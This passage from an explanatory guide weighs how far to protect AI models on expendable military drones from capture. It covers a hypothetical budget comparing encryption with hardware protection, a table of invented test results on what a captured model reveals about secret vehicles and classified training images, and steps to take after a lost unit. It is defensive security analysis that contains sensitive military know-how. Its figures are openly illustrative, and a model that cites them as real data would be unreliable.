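All these protections look excessive for expendable drones, and armies at war have made different choices, as with the encrypted Ukrainian software and the unencrypted Russian module described earlier.

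One position is to leave cheap drones unprotected, because sealed enclosures leave less money for drones, models change every few months, and a public base model trained on front-line images may hold little that an enemy lacks. The opposite position is to protect all of them, because armies lose cheap drones in the largest numbers and one readable module exposes every drone that runs the same version. A compromise is to protect only the model, by encrypting it with a key that is erased when the drone loses power.

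A hypothetical budget illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a drone costs $2,000, software encryption adds $20 and full hardware protection adds $600. An army with $200,000 can buy 100 unprotected drones, 99 with an encrypted model or 76 with full protection. If a drone with an uncompromised model hits its target 60 percent of the time, the 76 fully protected drones score about 46 hits. The 100 unprotected drones score more hits unless decoys based on the captured model push their success rate below 46 percent.

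Encryption alone gives about 59 hits if it holds until the next update, so protecting only the model is the best default. Full protection is better only if captors break the encryption quickly and decoys work well. Evidence on both points is poor, and nobody has published how much a captured model improves decoys in combat.

This calculation includes only hits, so it is useless for secrets that never expire. Winning more engagements with cheap drones doesn't justify exposing an intelligence source, and no $600 enclosure will protect the source for twenty years. Cheap drones should carry models trained without the 6,000 classified images. Leaving such a model unprotected is reasonable for a drone whose model changes every few weeks.

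### The fielding decision

The owner should decide on each secret separately, because averaging the results could hide a leaked source behind a strong result for the threshold. Protections count towards a pass only for secrets that expire before a captor can use them. For the rest, the owner assumes that the captor has the weights, so only the tests of what those weights reveal count. The results below are invented.

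| Secret | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Testers did not read it in 11 weeks | Field, if every unit gets the quarterly update |
| Stored maps | Readable while the unit runs | Field, but load only the mission's own route |
| Names of the nine publicly known vehicles | Analysts identified all nine | Accept, since enemy officers could guess most of them |
| Heat patterns of the three secret vehicles | Analysts marked four of five hot areas, against two with the control model | Do not field these three classes for general use |
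| Existence of classified images | Missions pass the membership audit, but one named image stands out | Retrain without that image and repeat the audit |

In this case the owner would field the nine-class version by default. The twelve-class version would have to pass the membership audit again, after the image is removed, before any special mission used it. According to AcqNotes, the programme manager recommends anti-tamper measures and a senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, decides on them. Neither owns the intelligence source, so the agency that supplied the images should have to consent in writing before any munition carries a model trained on them.

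The approval should name the exact model file, base model and hardware version, and it should lapse when any of them changes. It should also be reviewed when there is a new export customer or a published attack on the same kind of network.

### After a loss

Owners rarely learn whether a missing munition burned or landed intact. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one in a hundred lands with a working computer, so the chance of at least one such landing is 63 percent after 100 launches and 95 percent after 300. The owner should set a trigger in advance, such as one confirmed intact loss or 300 launches, and treat the model as disclosed once it is met, without waiting for proof.

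1. **Find out what the unit carried.** Its serial number should lead to a record of the model version, mission package, maps and keys.
2. **Change what can still change.** The owner cancels the keys and routes, moves the launch crew if the logs could reveal its position, and issues a new threshold.
3. **Replace the model.** Retraining takes about three hours at the rate assumed earlier, but testing takes weeks, so the owner needs an approved spare model before the first launch. A spare built on a different base model is less likely to fall for the same decoys. Units in distant stockpiles and in foreign customers' hands need it too.
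4. **Report the loss.** Allies and buyers with the same model should hear of it directly. A US programme may also get a formal channel. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a proposed Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House passed the bill in July 2026, but the Senate had not begun debating it at the time of the article.
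5. **Warn the owners of secrets that don't expire.** They need a list of the collection missions behind the lost model and the results of the reconstruction and membership tests.

The warning is urgent, even though the secret would have lasted for decades, because an intelligence agency may have to move a person, retire a sensor or change how an aircraft collects images before the captor works out where the training data came from. The owner should agree on the contact and the list of missions before fielding, and send the warning on the day the trigger is met.
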